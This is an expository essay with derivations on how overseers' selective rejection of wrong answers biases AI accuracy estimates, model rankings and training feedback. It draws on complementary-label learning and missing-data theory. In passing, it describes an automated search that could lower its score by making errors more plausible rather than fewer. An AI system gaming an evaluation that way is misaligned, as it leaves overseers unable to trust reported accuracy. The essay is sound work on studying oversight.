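# How AI evaluation and training are distorted when human overseers choose which errors to reveal

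## Complementary labels, missing data and selected rejections

People check the output of AI systems mainly to estimate how often a system is right and to produce feedback for training it. An overseer, meaning anyone who judges this output, such as an annotator, an expert or an ordinary user, often cannot give the right answer to a hard question but can say that a particular answer is wrong. If overseers mostly reject the answers that are easy to reject, the recorded errors are a selected sample of all the errors, and an accuracy estimate or a trained model based on them can be badly off. Statisticians have studied the general problem as one of missing data since the 1970s. Machine-learning researchers took up the narrower question of learning from rejected options in 2017.

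A medical exam question might describe a 60-year-old man with sudden, tearing chest pain that spreads to his back and a different blood pressure in each arm. The options are (A) aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's largest artery, (B) heart attack, (C) a blood clot in the lung, and (D) ringworm. The right answer is A. The reviewer is a dermatologist who can easily rule out D, but she has not treated chest pain in twenty years and is not sure that B is wrong. Suppose a language model answers B. The dermatologist correctly rejects D, but the model's mistake goes unrecorded. She would have caught the mistake if the model had answered D. A model good enough to make only plausible mistakes would therefore look nearly perfect to her.

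### Labels that name a wrong answer

Ishida, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning from Complementary Labels*, introduced the term complementary label for a label that names a class an item does not belong to. An ordinary label names the class it does belong to. Their motive was cost: picking the right class from a long list takes an annotator time, and picking one of the wrong ones is easier. With two classes the two kinds of label are equivalent, since "not 1" means "2". With K options and K above 2, a complementary label removes one candidate and leaves K−1 standing. In their tests on handwritten digits, a simple linear classifier that learned only from complementary labels reached about 95% accuracy when it had to tell three digits apart, and under 60% with all ten. (Ten digits are harder for any classifier, so the labels do not account for the whole drop.)

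To learn anything from such labels, Ishida and colleagues had to assume something about how the wrong option gets picked. They assumed that each of an item's K−1 wrong options, its distractors, is equally likely to be the one revealed. This is the uniform selection assumption. If Y is the correct option and Ȳ the revealed wrong one,

Pr(Ȳ = j | Y = k) = 1/(K−1) for every j ≠ k.

They also described a way to make it true, in which the person running the study draws one class at random and asks a crowdworker whether the item belongs to it. A yes gives an ordinary label, and a no gives a complementary one.

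*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives a stronger reason to care about complementary labels than their low cost. Yin and colleagues observe that experts specialise more narrowly as problems get harder, so that for some questions no single person can verify an answer. A cardiologist may be unable to name a patient's disease but still be sure that it is not a heart disease. An engineer may not know why a large service crashed but can confirm that the fault is not in her component. In such cases, complementary labels may be most of the human supervision available, and Yin and colleagues showed that a suitable formula can use them to estimate accuracy without an answer key. Their protocol ensures uniform selection by sending each question to a randomly chosen specialist, who answers yes or no about one option. The dermatologist above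 followed no such protocol and chose for herself what to reject.

### The answer key as a table with holes

Missing-data theory starts from a hypothetical complete table. In *Introduction to Missing Data*, Enders (2022) splits that table into observed values, Y_obs, and missing values, Y_mis, and adds an indicator M that equals 1 wherever a value is missing. Multiple-choice evaluation fits this scheme if each option of each question gets its own cell, containing "right" or "wrong". The table for the chest-pain question looks like this:

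| Option | Complete table | Dermatologist's record | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, aortic dissection | right | blank | 1 |
| B, heart attack | wrong | blank | 1 |
| C, clot in the lung | wrong | blank | 1 |
| D, ringworm | wrong | wrong | 0 |

A thousand such questions make 4,000 cells. One rejection per question fills 1,000 of them, whereas one ordinary label per question would fill all 4,000, because exactly one option is right and identifying it shows that the others are wrong. The dermatologist's silence about B is not an endorsement of B, because a blank cell records no verdict. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) makes this point about passive signals such as whether a user copied a chatbot's reply, since users don't necessarily dislike the replies they don't copy.

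Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976) examines when an analyst may ignore the process that made the data missing. It uses the terms "missing at random" and "observed at random". Textbooks now use a three-way classification, which Enders credits to Rubin and colleagues, based on what the probability of a missing value depends on.

Data are missing completely at random if that chance depends on nothing in the table:

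Pr(M | Y_obs, Y_mis) = Pr(M).

*Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, an online textbook section, gives the example of a weighing scale whose batteries run out. The equivalent in AI feedback is a logging server that occasionally fails, or a company that sends experts a random 1% of its chatbot's replies.

Data are missing at random if the chance of a blank depends only on things the analyst has observed:

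Pr(M | Y_obs, Y_mis) = Pr(M | Y_obs).

The name "missing at random" is misleading, because which data are missing can be systematic. For example, users might rate replies about programming far more often than replies about cooking. The condition still holds if good and bad replies within each topic are equally likely to be rated and the analyst knows each reply's topic. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, write it as P(R | Y, c) = P(R | c), where R is whether a reply got feedback, Y is whether the reply was satisfactory and c is its topic.

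Data are missing not at random (MNAR) if the chance that a value is missing still depends on unobserved values after the analyst accounts for everything observed. In the standard AI example, users are more likely to leave a rating (R = 1) when they are annoyed (Y = 0) than when they are satisfied (Y = 1), so P(R = 1 | Y = 0) > P(R = 1 | Y = 1). The dermatologist's record is also MNAR, because whether a wrong answer enters it depends on how obviously wrong the answer is, which nobody recorded.

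Of the two systematic kinds of missing data, an analyst can correct for the kind called missing at random. Suppose half of a chatbot's replies concern medicine, where 90% are right, and half concern law, where 60% are, so overall accuracy is 75%. Users give feedback on 2% of the medical replies and 6% of the legal ones, and within each field correctness has no influence on who responds. Legal replies then make up three quarters of the feedback, and the raw average is 67.5%. An analyst who recorded the topics can weight each topic's accuracy by the topic's share of all replies instead of its share of the feedback, which recovers the 75%. The same correction works for single options if the overseer's choice of which option to check depends only on recorded features, such as the option's medical specialty. It fails if correctness affects who gives feedback within a topic. Morandi and Viswanathan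 call missing at random a strong assumption, and their preferred model relaxes it.

### When the overseer volunteers a rejection

An overseer who volunteers a rejection chooses among the wrong options, so she never reveals the correct one. The chance that a cell gets filled therefore depends on the value in that cell. With four options and an even choice among the three wrong ones, the chance is 1/3 if the option is wrong and 0 if it is right. Taken one cell at a time, the data are missing not at random (MNAR), however evenly she chooses. An analyst who treated the filled cells as a random sample of all cells would conclude that every option on the exam is wrong.

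Even so, the uniform case does no damage. *Ignorability in Statistical and Probabilistic Inference* (Jaeger, 2011) states Rubin's condition in symbols. An item's whole pattern of blanks must have the same probability under every complete table that fits the observation. The observation "D is wrong" fits three tables, with A, B or C as the right answer, and a uniform overseer names D with probability 1/3 under each of them. By this definition, the data are missing at random after all. They are not missing completely at random, because that would require the probability to be 1/3 when D is the right answer too, and it is 0.

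The two readings conflict partly because of terminology. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?*, complained that authors use the term inconsistently. Mealli and Rubin (2015), in *Clarifying missing at random and related definitions*, pointed out that the condition is not in general a statement about conditional independence, which is what a cell-by-cell check tests. In practice, the label matters less than the fact that the analyst knows the rule. The factor 1/(K−1) is the same for every remaining candidate, so it cancels, and the analyst can treat "the overseer named D" as meaning only "D is wrong".

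Jaeger uses the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show host opens a losing door, to show how the rule for choosing what to reveal changes the inference. The same reasoning applies to a model answering a question with three options, all equally likely beforehand. Suppose the model answers A. The overseer always rejects one wrong option but never the one the model chose, and flips a coin if that leaves two. She rejects B. If A is right, she had a 1/2 chance of rejecting B; if C is right, she was certain to. The chance that the model is right therefore stays at 1/3, and C's chance rises to 2/3. Someone who considered only that B is wrong would put both at 1/2, mistakenly counting the fact that A wasn't rejected as evidence for A, even though the rule protected it from rejection. The answer 1/2 is correct in a companion example, where the host doesn't know the contestant's choice and flips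 a fair coin to decide which of the two losing doors to open.

The contestant in the first version still gets the right answer because she knows how the host behaves. An analyst can likewise correct for a lopsided rule if she knows what it is. The problem arises when the rule is unknown and depends on how obvious an error is. The dermatologist does not mean to overlook the model's errors, but she passes over plausible wrong answers, and a capable model's wrong answers tend to be plausible. The effect therefore runs in the same direction as the host's.

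If an overseer always names exactly one wrong option, and any option could be the right one, the data are missing at random only when she chooses evenly among the wrong options. Gill and Grünwald (2008), in *An Algorithmic and a Geometric Characterization of Coarsening at Random*, work through the three-option case, where she must choose between the two wrong options with a fair coin. The algebra carries over to K options. Let π_j be the probability of naming option j when it is wrong. Missingness at random requires π_j to be the same whichever other option is right. When option k is right, the probabilities of naming the others must add up to 1, so the sum of all the π's minus π_k equals 1. Since this holds for every k, all the π's must equal 1/(K−1).

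Jaeger treats this kind of fragility as a reason to trust only processes that select completely at random. Gill and Grünwald answer that a uniform draw is natural and needs no fine-tuning, though they agree that the in-between cases will be very rare in practice. For human overseers, Jaeger's worry seems more serious, because people don't use a random draw to decide which mistakes to point out.

*Learning with Biased Complementary Labels* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2017) gives two reasons to expect annotators to name some incorrect classes more often than others. First, the choice depends on the item. Annotators asked for a digit that a handwritten "3" is not are more likely to say "1" than "8", because an 8 looks more like a 3. Second, the choice depends on the annotator's experience. Someone who knows monkeys better than prairie dogs will tend to label a picture of a meerkat "not a monkey",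 although "not a prairie dog" would be just as true and would better help a model distinguish two similar animals. Some incorrect classes may have no chance of being named. *Recent advances in weakly supervised learning* (Wang, Niu and Sugiyama, 2026) still lists uniform selection among the conditions that often fail in practice.

### Selection is not noise

In all of these cases the overseer tells the truth. Selection concerns which true errors she reveals. Noise is a different fault: she rejects the correct option by mistake. Mai, Lin and Nguyen (2026), in *CAVA*, draw the line in the same place. For them a complementary label is valid if it names any wrong class whatever, and the only faulty label is one that names the true class, which they call diagonal noise. (The name comes from the transition matrix, a table of the probability that each option is revealed as wrong, given the true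 class. Its diagonal holds the mistaken rejections, and Yu and colleagues set that diagonal to zero, so theirs is a theory of selection without noise.)

Noise quickly does harm because a valid label rules out one wrong class, while a noisy one trains the model to suppress the right answer. The analysis by Mai and colleagues also gives the noise rate at which the labels carry no information. With K balanced classes and evenly spread valid rejections, that rate is 1/K, or one mistaken rejection in four when there are four options. At that rate, the items marked "not D" have the same mix of classes as the whole collection.

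Noise and selection also need different remedies. A second expert can find noise by checking the recorded rejections one by one. The same audit cannot find selection, because every rejection of ringworm would pass and the heart-attack answers would still be missing from the file. Strong selection may even reduce noise, since an overseer who rejects only absurd answers will seldom be mistaken, so a record with few errors can be a sign of strong selection. Real collections tend to have both problems. *libcll* (2024), which presents a software toolkit for complementary-label learning, notes both in a set of human-labelled photographs.

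Estimating the size of the distortion requires both mathematics, to establish what we can infer about accuracy from selected rejections, and experiments with human labellers, human reviewers and language models. User ratings from deployed systems add evidence from outside the laboratory, and work on randomised checking is relevant to avoiding the problem.

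## Theory: how selected rejections shift an accuracy estimate

Yin and colleagues estimate accuracy from the option the model chose on each question and one option that an overseer has ruled out. If the two match, the model was wrong. If they differ, the model may have been right or may have picked another wrong option. The formula estimates how often each of these happened, based on an assumption about how the overseer picked the option to reject.

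### The estimator under uniform selection

Let A be the model's true accuracy on questions with K options (three or more), and let q be the share of questions on which the model avoids the revealed wrong option.

When the model is right, it always avoids the revealed option, because the overseer rejects only wrong ones. These questions contribute A to q. When the model is wrong, it has picked one of the K−1 distractors and the overseer has revealed one of them. Under uniform selection the two coincide with probability 1/(K−1), so the model avoids the revealed option with probability (K−2)/(K−1). Adding the two cases gives

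q = A + (1−A) × (K−2)/(K−1) = (A + K − 2)/(K−1),

and solving for A gives the estimator:

A = (K−1)q − (K−2).

If a model makes 300 mistakes on 1,000 four-option questions, a uniform overseer will reject the model's answer on about 100 of them. Then q is 0.9 and the formula gives 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7, the model's true accuracy. The raw figure of 90% would greatly overstate accuracy, because even a model that guesses at random avoids the revealed option 75% of the time.

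The formula is easier to follow when written in terms of errors. Call it a hit when the overseer's rejection lands on the model's answer. Then

estimated error = (K−1) × hit rate.

With four options, each hit stands for three errors, one that the overseer happened to expose and two that she didn't.

This is a special case of an older result. In *Complementary-Label Learning for Arbitrary Losses and Models*, Ishida, Niu and colleagues (2018) showed how to compute a classifier's average loss, the penalty that training is meant to minimise, without knowing any correct class. Under uniform selection, the ordinary loss has the same average as a substitute. The substitute is the sum of the classifier's losses with each of the K classes in turn treated as correct, minus K−1 times its loss with the revealed class treated as correct. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the sum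 is always K−1, because any answer is wrong for all classes but one. The subtracted term is also K−1, unless the revealed class is the classifier's own answer, in which case it is 0. The substitute is therefore K−1 for a hit and 0 otherwise, as above.

Ishida and colleagues wanted the result partly for validation, which here means choosing between candidate models or settings without ordinary labels to test them on. A fault in the estimate can therefore affect which model a developer keeps, as well as the score she reports.

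### Dropping the assumption

The derivation assumes uniform selection at only one step, where it uses 1/(K−1) as the chance that the overseer reveals the model's answer when that answer is wrong. Yin and colleagues warn that systematically preferring certain wrong options, such as hard ones, would bias the estimate, and that asking raters for the "most plausible wrong option" would break the assumption. Their own protocol avoids the problem, and they leave biased labels as an extension. They do not calculate the size of the bias, but the algebra is short.

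Keep everything else the same and let h be the actual chance of a hit when the model is wrong. The hit rate is then h × (1−A). The analyst, who still believes in uniform selection, multiplies it by K−1:

estimated error = (K−1) × h × (1−A) = ρ × true error,

where

ρ = (K−1) × Pr(the revealed option is the model's answer | the model is wrong).

The reveal ratio ρ (not a standard term) is how often the overseer reveals the model's wrong answer, divided by how often a uniform overseer would. The estimate is right on average at ρ = 1 and misses half the errors at ρ = 0.5.

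The ratio can be anything from 0 to K−1. The Monty Hall overseer, who never rejects the option the model chose, has a ratio of 0, and her record shows a perfect model however bad the model is. At the other extreme, an overseer might look at the model's answer first and reject it whenever it is wrong. With four options her ratio is 3, so a 10% error rate reads as 30%. (She doesn't need the formula, since her hit rate already equals the error rate.)

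Many feedback forms show the user a single output and ask whether it is bad. There are no other options to reject, so the analyst estimates the error rate as the share of outputs rejected, with no multiplier. If users reject no good outputs, that share equals the true error rate times the fraction of errors that users catch and report. This fraction plays the same role as ρ, except that it cannot exceed 1.

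A high ratio sometimes produces an impossible estimate. With ρ = 3 and a true error rate of 40%, the formula returns an accuracy of −20%, so the analyst knows that something has gone wrong. A ratio below 1 raises the estimated accuracy but never pushes it outside the possible range, so the analyst gets no such warning.

### Bias matters only if it tracks the model's errors

What determines ρ on a single question? Suppose the overseer doesn't see the model's answer, so that the two choose independently. For each distractor j, let m_j be the probability that the model picks it, given that the model is wrong, and let r_j be the probability that the overseer reveals it. Each set of probabilities adds up to 1 over the K−1 distractors. The chance of a hit is the sum of the products m_j r_j, and so

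ρ = (K−1) × Σ m_j r_j.

The covariance of m and r across the distractors is the mean of their products minus the product of their means. Both means are 1/(K−1), so

Cov(m, r) = Σ m_j r_j /(K−1) − 1/(K−1)².

Substituting one into the other gives

ρ = 1 + (K−1)² × Cov(m, r).

So an overseer's bias doesn't distort the estimate by itself. If she rejects one distractor 70% of the time and the others 20% and 10%, but the model's errors fall evenly on all three, the covariance is zero and ρ is exactly 1. Likewise, if the model's errors all fall on one distractor, an overseer who rejects all three equally often still gives an unbiased estimate. The estimate is biased when both the rejections and the errors are uneven and the two patterns are related.

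Some biases are therefore fairly harmless. An overseer who can rule out every wrong option might always name the first wrong one on the list. If the software shuffles the options, position is unrelated to content, and her habit doesn't matter unless the model also favours early positions and sees the same order. The bias in Yu and colleagues' handwritten-digit example is worse. An image classifier that misreads a 3 will often take it for an 8 because the two look alike, which is also why people hesitate to reject the 8.

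Over a whole set of questions, ρ is the average of the single-question ratios, weighted by how likely the model is to get each question wrong. Suppose half the questions are easy, with a 2% error rate and ρ = 1, and half are hard, with a 40% error rate and ρ = 0.4. The overall ρ is about 0.43. Even-handed rejections on the easy questions barely raise it, because the model makes few of its errors there.

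### A worked example

Suppose the three distractors in a four-option question have plausibility scores of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose also that overseers reveal a distractor with probability proportional to exp(−plausibility), and that the model, when it errs, picks one with probability proportional to exp(plausibility). Overseers are then least likely to reject the distractor that the model is most likely to pick.

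| Plausibility | Chance the overseer reveals it (r) | Chance the model picks it, if wrong (m) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.0% | 66.5% | 6.0% |
| 1 | 24.5% | 24.5% | 6.0% |
| 0 | 66.5% | 9.0% | 6.0% |

The products add up to 18%, compared with 33% for a uniform overseer, so ρ is about 0.54. If the model is wrong on 30% of such questions, the error rate estimated from the feedback is 16%, and the model's accuracy appears to be 84% when it is really 70%.

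Collecting more feedback does not help. With 1,000 questions, the usual 95% confidence interval for the error rate would run from about 12% to 20%. With 100,000, it would run from 15.8% to 16.6%. Both intervals exclude the true error rate, but the second looks more reliable because it is narrower.

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, calls the survey version of this the Big Data Paradox. He starts from an exact identity for any selected sample. The average of the recorded values minus the average of all values equals the covariance between a value and whether it was recorded, divided by the share recorded. The identity holds without a probability model, as long as the recorded values are true.

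The identity also fits rejections. List every distractor of every question, and mark which ones the overseer revealed and which ones the model chose. The overseer has then "recorded" one distractor in K−1, and the identity becomes

estimated error − true error = (K−1)² × Cov(revealed, chosen),

with the covariance taken over the whole list. This is the single-question formula again, now in terms of what happened instead of probabilities. It also shows how weak the link between the two can be. In the worked example, the correlation between "revealed" and "chosen" is only about −0.11, which most people would dismiss in a scatter plot, and it hides almost half the errors. Meng gives a more dramatic case from polling before the 2016 US presidential election. A correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it made some 2.3 million survey responses no more accurate than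 a simple random sample of about 400.

An analyst who knew r could correct the estimate. The multiplier K−1 is one divided by the uniform chance of revealing an option, and for each hit she could replace it with one divided by the actual chance of revealing that option. A hit on the most plausible distractor in the table would then count as 11 errors (1/0.09), and a hit on the least plausible as 1.5. This brings the estimate back to 30% on average. The correction fails if overseers never reveal some option that the model picks, because those errors are never recorded and so can't be weighted.

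### When the worse model scores higher

The ratio ρ depends on both the model and the group of overseers, so two models judged by the same people can have quite different ratios. Selected feedback can therefore rank models incorrectly. If every model had the same ρ, the ranking would be correct, because all the estimated error rates would shrink or grow by the same factor.

| | True accuracy | True error | ρ | Estimated error | Estimated accuracy |
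|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 30% | 0.3 | 9% | 91% |
| Model B | 80% | 20% | 1.5 | 30% | 70% |

Model B is better by ten points and appears worse by 21.

The same overseers, those in the worked example, would produce both ratios. Model A has a ratio of 0.3 if it makes 94% of its errors on the most plausible distractor and the rest on the second. Model B has a ratio of 1.5 if two thirds of its errors fall on the least plausible distractor and the others split evenly. B might be a strong model that occasionally glitches and outputs something silly, and A a weaker one whose errors sound sensible. Overseers who prefer to reject silly answers catch a larger share of B's errors than of A's.

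A smaller difference in ρ would also reverse the ranking. A makes 1.5 times as many errors as B, so the ranking flips whenever B's ρ is more than 1.5 times A's. If two models have error rates of 10% and 11%, it flips when the better model's ρ is just over 10% higher. Leading models are often this close, and I expect differences in ρ of that size to be common.

The effect is worse when someone optimises against the score. Yin and colleagues used complementary labels, which their procedure drew uniformly, to guide an automated search for better AI workflows. With self-selected labels, such a search would minimise ρ × error. It could succeed by finding a workflow that makes fewer mistakes, or one that makes the same number of more plausible mistakes, and the score would not show which it had found.

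### Mistaken rejections push the other way

So far the overseer has never rejected a correct answer. Suppose now that a fraction ν of the labels do so by mistake, and that these mistakes are equally common whether the model is right or wrong. There are then two ways to get a hit. The model may be right and the label mistaken, or the model may be wrong and the label valid. Multiplying by K−1 as before,

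estimated error = (K−1) × ν × A + (1−ν) × ρ × (1−A).

With four options, uniform selection, a true error rate of 10% and 4% of labels mistaken, the first term is 3 × 0.04 × 0.9 = 10.8% and the second is 0.96 × 10% = 9.6%. The estimate is therefore 20.4%, about twice the true rate. Most of the overestimate comes from the multiplier. The formula counts every hit as three errors, so each mistaken rejection of a correct answer adds three nonexistent errors. With ten options the multiplier is nine, and the same 4% of mistaken labels raises the estimate to 42%.

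With ρ = 1 the expression simplifies to

estimated error = (K−1)ν + (1 − Kν) × true error.

In the four-option case, the measured error rate is 12% plus 0.84 times the true error rate, so a perfect model would appear to be wrong on 12% of questions. Differences between models shrink by 16%, but their ranking stays the same, which is not guaranteed under selection. At ν = 1/K the second term disappears and every model gets the same score. Mai and colleagues found that the labels carry no information at this same point.

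The effects of selection and noise can cancel out. If a model's true error rate is 30%, overseers with a ratio of 0.75 and the same 4% of mistaken labels would give an estimate of exactly 30%. An analyst who checked only this model against an answer key would conclude that her feedback was sound. But if the true error rate were 10%, the estimate would be 18%.

The upward push also depends on which questions the overseers mislabel. Overseers and the model probably both make more mistakes on hard questions. In the extreme case, every mistaken label would fall on a question the model got wrong, and the overseer would reject the correct option instead of the model's answer. Noise would then remove hits rather than add them, and the 10% error rate would be estimated as 6%.

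Meng's identity does not cover any of this. In *Big data, big problems*, a reply to a critique of their group's COVID-19 survey, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) say that one limit of his framework is that it does not allow for measurement error. This is a serious gap for complementary labels. *CLImage* (2023), which presents images that people labelled with wrong classes, identifies label noise as the main obstacle to learning from such labels in practice.

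### Why the ratio may fall as models improve

Algebraically, ρ can be above or below 1. There is some reason to think that when overseers choose freely, ρ tends to be below 1 and to fall as models improve. This is an inference from several findings about models and people, and none of those studies measured ρ.

First, more accurate models are more likely to make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of 71 language models on about 14,000 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against the 33% expected if they picked among the wrong options at random. Agreement rose with accuracy. Their regression implies about 52% agreement for two models from different companies that are each one standard deviation less accurate than average,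 and about 74% for two that are each one standard deviation more accurate. Newer models also tend to share errors. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions and found that those answering incorrectly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, often because of one "attractive-but-wrong option".

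For comparison, two models that drew their errors independently from the m column of the worked example would agree 51% of the time, so the example does not exaggerate how unevenly errors fall. Some of the observed agreement may come from wrong answer keys, though, since good models will all "fail" in the same way when the key is wrong.

Concentrated errors move ρ away from 1 only if overseers treat the favoured distractor differently from the rest. Suppose overseers keep the reveal probabilities in the table while the model's preference for plausible errors gets stronger. Then ρ is 1 for a model that errs at random, 0.54 for the model in the table, and 0.35 for a model that picks errors in proportion to exp(2 × plausibility). It reaches its minimum of 0.27 for a model that makes only the most plausible error.

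*Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) tests whether models choose the same distractors (wrong options) as people. It uses real students' responses to 3,202 four-option questions to rank each question's distractors by how many students chose them, then counts how often each model's errors fell on the first, second and third. The last column below adds a hypothetical overseer who reveals errors on those distractors 10%, 30% and 60% of the time, respectively, assuming that people seldom reject what many of them believe.

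| Model (parameters) | Wrong answers | Split over students' 1st / 2nd / 3rd choice | ρ for the hypothetical overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion | 1,887 | 49.2 / 33.1 / 17.7% | 0.76 |
| Llama, 70 billion | 747 | 54.2 / 30.5 / 15.3% | 0.71 |
| Qwen, 0.5 billion | 1,781 | 51.6 / 32.6 / 15.8% | 0.73 |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 561 | 58.6 / 29.1 / 12.3% | 0.66 |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 435 | 59.3 / 25.1 / 15.6% | 0.68 |

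The ratio is below 1 throughout and is lower for the larger models, but the drop is small and does not continue in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen. Liu and colleagues emphasise how similar small and large models are. The result also depends on the answer format. When the models scored the text of each option separately instead of choosing a letter, their errors were spread more evenly, and the same overseer would have a ratio of 0.93 for the smallest Qwen and 0.88 for the largest. These results modestly support a decline in the ratio as models get larger, and more strongly support the claim that models and people tend to choose the same wrong answers.

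Outside multiple choice, *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that fluent language and citations strongly shape how people evaluate a model's answers and can hide factual errors. If newer models write more fluently even when they are wrong, that would also lower the share of errors that people report.

Replacing the human with another language model would not obviously help, because two models often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues tested models as judges that mark an answer correct when it matches their own. Each judge tended to overstate the accuracy of weaker models because it approved the errors it shared with them.

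A falling reveal ratio would make progress look faster than it is. Suppose three successive models have true error rates of 30%, 10% and 3%, and reveal ratios of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. The error rates estimated from feedback would be 27%, 5% and 0.6%, a 45-fold drop, although the true rate fell only tenfold. The last estimate is the closest of the three in percentage points, but it is too low by a factor of five, which matters more to anyone who needs to know how often a medical or legal system fails.

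The inference could fail for expert overseers. People who don't know the answer avoid rejecting a tempting option, but experts know their field's common mistakes and may look for those first. An experienced pharmacist will probably name a familiar dosing error before an absurd one. Her ratio could be well above 1, and it would rise as models converged on that error. Where workers choose labels freely, Ishida and colleagues suggest deliberately producing a similar effect by paying more for certain classes, because the labels may otherwise be "too obvious and uninformative". That may give a classifier more to learn from, but if the harder labels are also the model's most common mistakes, the accuracy estimate will be too low instead of too high.

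## Theory: why the feedback cannot show how it was selected

An analyst can't work out the reveal ratio, the chance that an overseer reveals an error, from the feedback. The feedback gives her only the true error rate multiplied by that ratio, and many pairs of numbers have the same product. If she knew the ratio, she could divide her estimated error rate by it to get the true one.

### Different explanations for the same ratings

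Suppose users of a chatbot give a thumbs-up to 10 of 1,000 replies, a thumbs-down to 20, and no rating to the other 970. To separate selection from noise, suppose also that every rating is accurate. What share of the 1,000 replies is good?

Perhaps a third of them are good, and all users respond at the same rate of 3%. Then 333 good replies produce 10 thumbs-up, and 667 bad ones produce 20 thumbs-down. Or perhaps 80% are good, satisfied users respond 1.25% of the time and dissatisfied users 10% of the time. Then 800 good replies produce 10 thumbs-up, and 200 bad ones produce 20 thumbs-down. Other combinations work just as well:

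| Share of replies that are good | Response rate of satisfied users | Response rate of dissatisfied users | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.2% | 10 | 20 |
| 33% | 3% | 3% | 10 | 20 |
| 80% | 1.25% | 10% | 10 | 20 |
| 95% | 1.05% | 40% | 10 | 20 |

Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, write the relation behind this table as

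P(Y = y) = α(y)/π(y).

Here α(y) is the share of all replies that have quality y and also have a rating, and π(y) is the response rate for replies of that quality. The analyst can calculate from the ratings that α is 1% for good replies and 2% for bad ones, but can't calculate π without knowing how many of the unrated replies were good. That leaves two equations and three unknowns (the share of good replies and the two response rates). The share of good replies is therefore unidentified, meaning that even unlimited data of the same kind would not determine it.

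The missing information comes down to one number. If dissatisfied users are k times as likely to respond as satisfied ones, then

good replies / bad replies = (10/20) × k.

With k = 1 there is one good reply for every two bad ones, and with k = 8 there are four good ones for every bad one. A million chats would produce about 10,000 thumbs-up and 20,000 thumbs-down in either case.

Rejected options have the same problem. Suppose overseers reject the model's answer on 10% of four-option questions. The model's error rate is 30% if they reject a third of its wrong answers, as uniform overseers would, 50% if they reject a fifth, and 10% if they reject all of them.

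### The equal-fit theorem

An analyst cannot settle whether data are missing at random by fitting several models of how people respond and keeping the one that fits best. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008) proved this in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*. For any model with data missing not at random (MNAR) that an analyst fits, there is a model with data missing at random that fits the observed data exactly as well.

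The proof splits the fitted model into three factors:

f(r) × f(y_obs | r) × f(y_mis | y_obs, r),

where r is the pattern of blanks. The first factor is how often each pattern occurs, and the second is the distribution of the observed values within each pattern. The third is the distribution of the missing values, and it comes entirely from the analyst's assumptions. Molenberghs and colleagues replace it with a distribution that depends on the observed values but not on the pattern, which they show is equivalent to the data being missing at random. The fit can't change, because the likelihood of the observed data adds up over all possible missing values, and the third factor adds up to 1 both before and after the replacement.

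In the chatbot example, the 80% explanation implies that 790 of the 970 unrated replies are good, or 81%. In its counterpart, everyone responds at a rate of 3%, so the unrated replies are like the rated ones and a third of them are good.

Despite the theorem, the two models are not interchangeable. *On Ignorability Beyond Missing at Random* (2026) notes that this kind of counterpart preserves the distribution of the observed data but generally changes that of the complete data. Accuracy is a property of the complete data, so two models that fit the observed data identically can imply different accuracies.

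Goodness-of-fit tests therefore can't show whether feedback is free of selection. A test of "missing at random" against "missing not at random" compares only one specific model of each kind. If the missing-not-at-random model fits better, some other missing-at-random model would have fit the data equally well. Molenberghs and colleagues accept such tests only when the analyst already believes in the family of models she is choosing from.

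Their example is a survey that the Slovenian government ran a month before the country's plebiscite on independence from Yugoslavia. Pollsters asked people whether they favoured independence and whether they would vote. Not voting in the plebiscite would count as a no. About a quarter of the 2,074 respondents answered "don't know" to at least one of the two questions. Molenberghs and colleagues fitted nine models of who says "don't know", and four of them reproduced the observed answers perfectly. One assumes that whether people answer a question depends on their opinion on that question, and it estimates that 74.1% would turn out and vote yes. Another assumes that it depends on their opinion on the other question, and gives 86.7%. The other two give 76.4% and 81.9%. The 95% confidence intervals of the lowest and highest estimates don't overlap, although the models fit equally well.

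All four models have the same missing-at-random counterpart, which gives 89.2%, close to the actual plebiscite result of 88.5%. Molenberghs and colleagues take this as support for using missing at random as the main analysis. It does support that choice for this survey, but only because the estimate could later be checked against the plebiscite. Voters who say "don't know" have little in common with reviewers who reject only obvious errors, so missing at random may not work as well for AI feedback.

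Data can still refute particular missing-data models. *On Testability and Goodness of Fit Tests in Missing Data Models* (2022) gives examples, some of them MNAR, that have fewer parameters than the observed data could support, which leaves a restriction to test. Uniform selection can also be tested. Suppose 100 reviewers each reject one option on the chest-pain question, and 90 reject ringworm while 10 reject the blood clot. Uniform reviewers would have split about evenly among the three wrong options, so these reviewers are not uniform. If they never reject a right answer, ringworm and the clot must both be wrong. But the right answer could still be either aortic dissection or the model's answer, heart attack. Repeated labels would eventually single out the right answer if reviewers rejected every wrong option at least occasionally. But reviewers who select errors by obviousness are unlikely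 to reject the wrong options that a good model would choose.

### What can restore a single answer

*Causal and Counterfactual Views of Missing Data Models* (2022) makes the general point that the quantities of interest in an MNAR model can't be identified from the observed data without assumptions. To get a single answer, an analyst needs an assumption or information from outside the ratings. In the chatbot example, anything that fixes the value of k would be enough.

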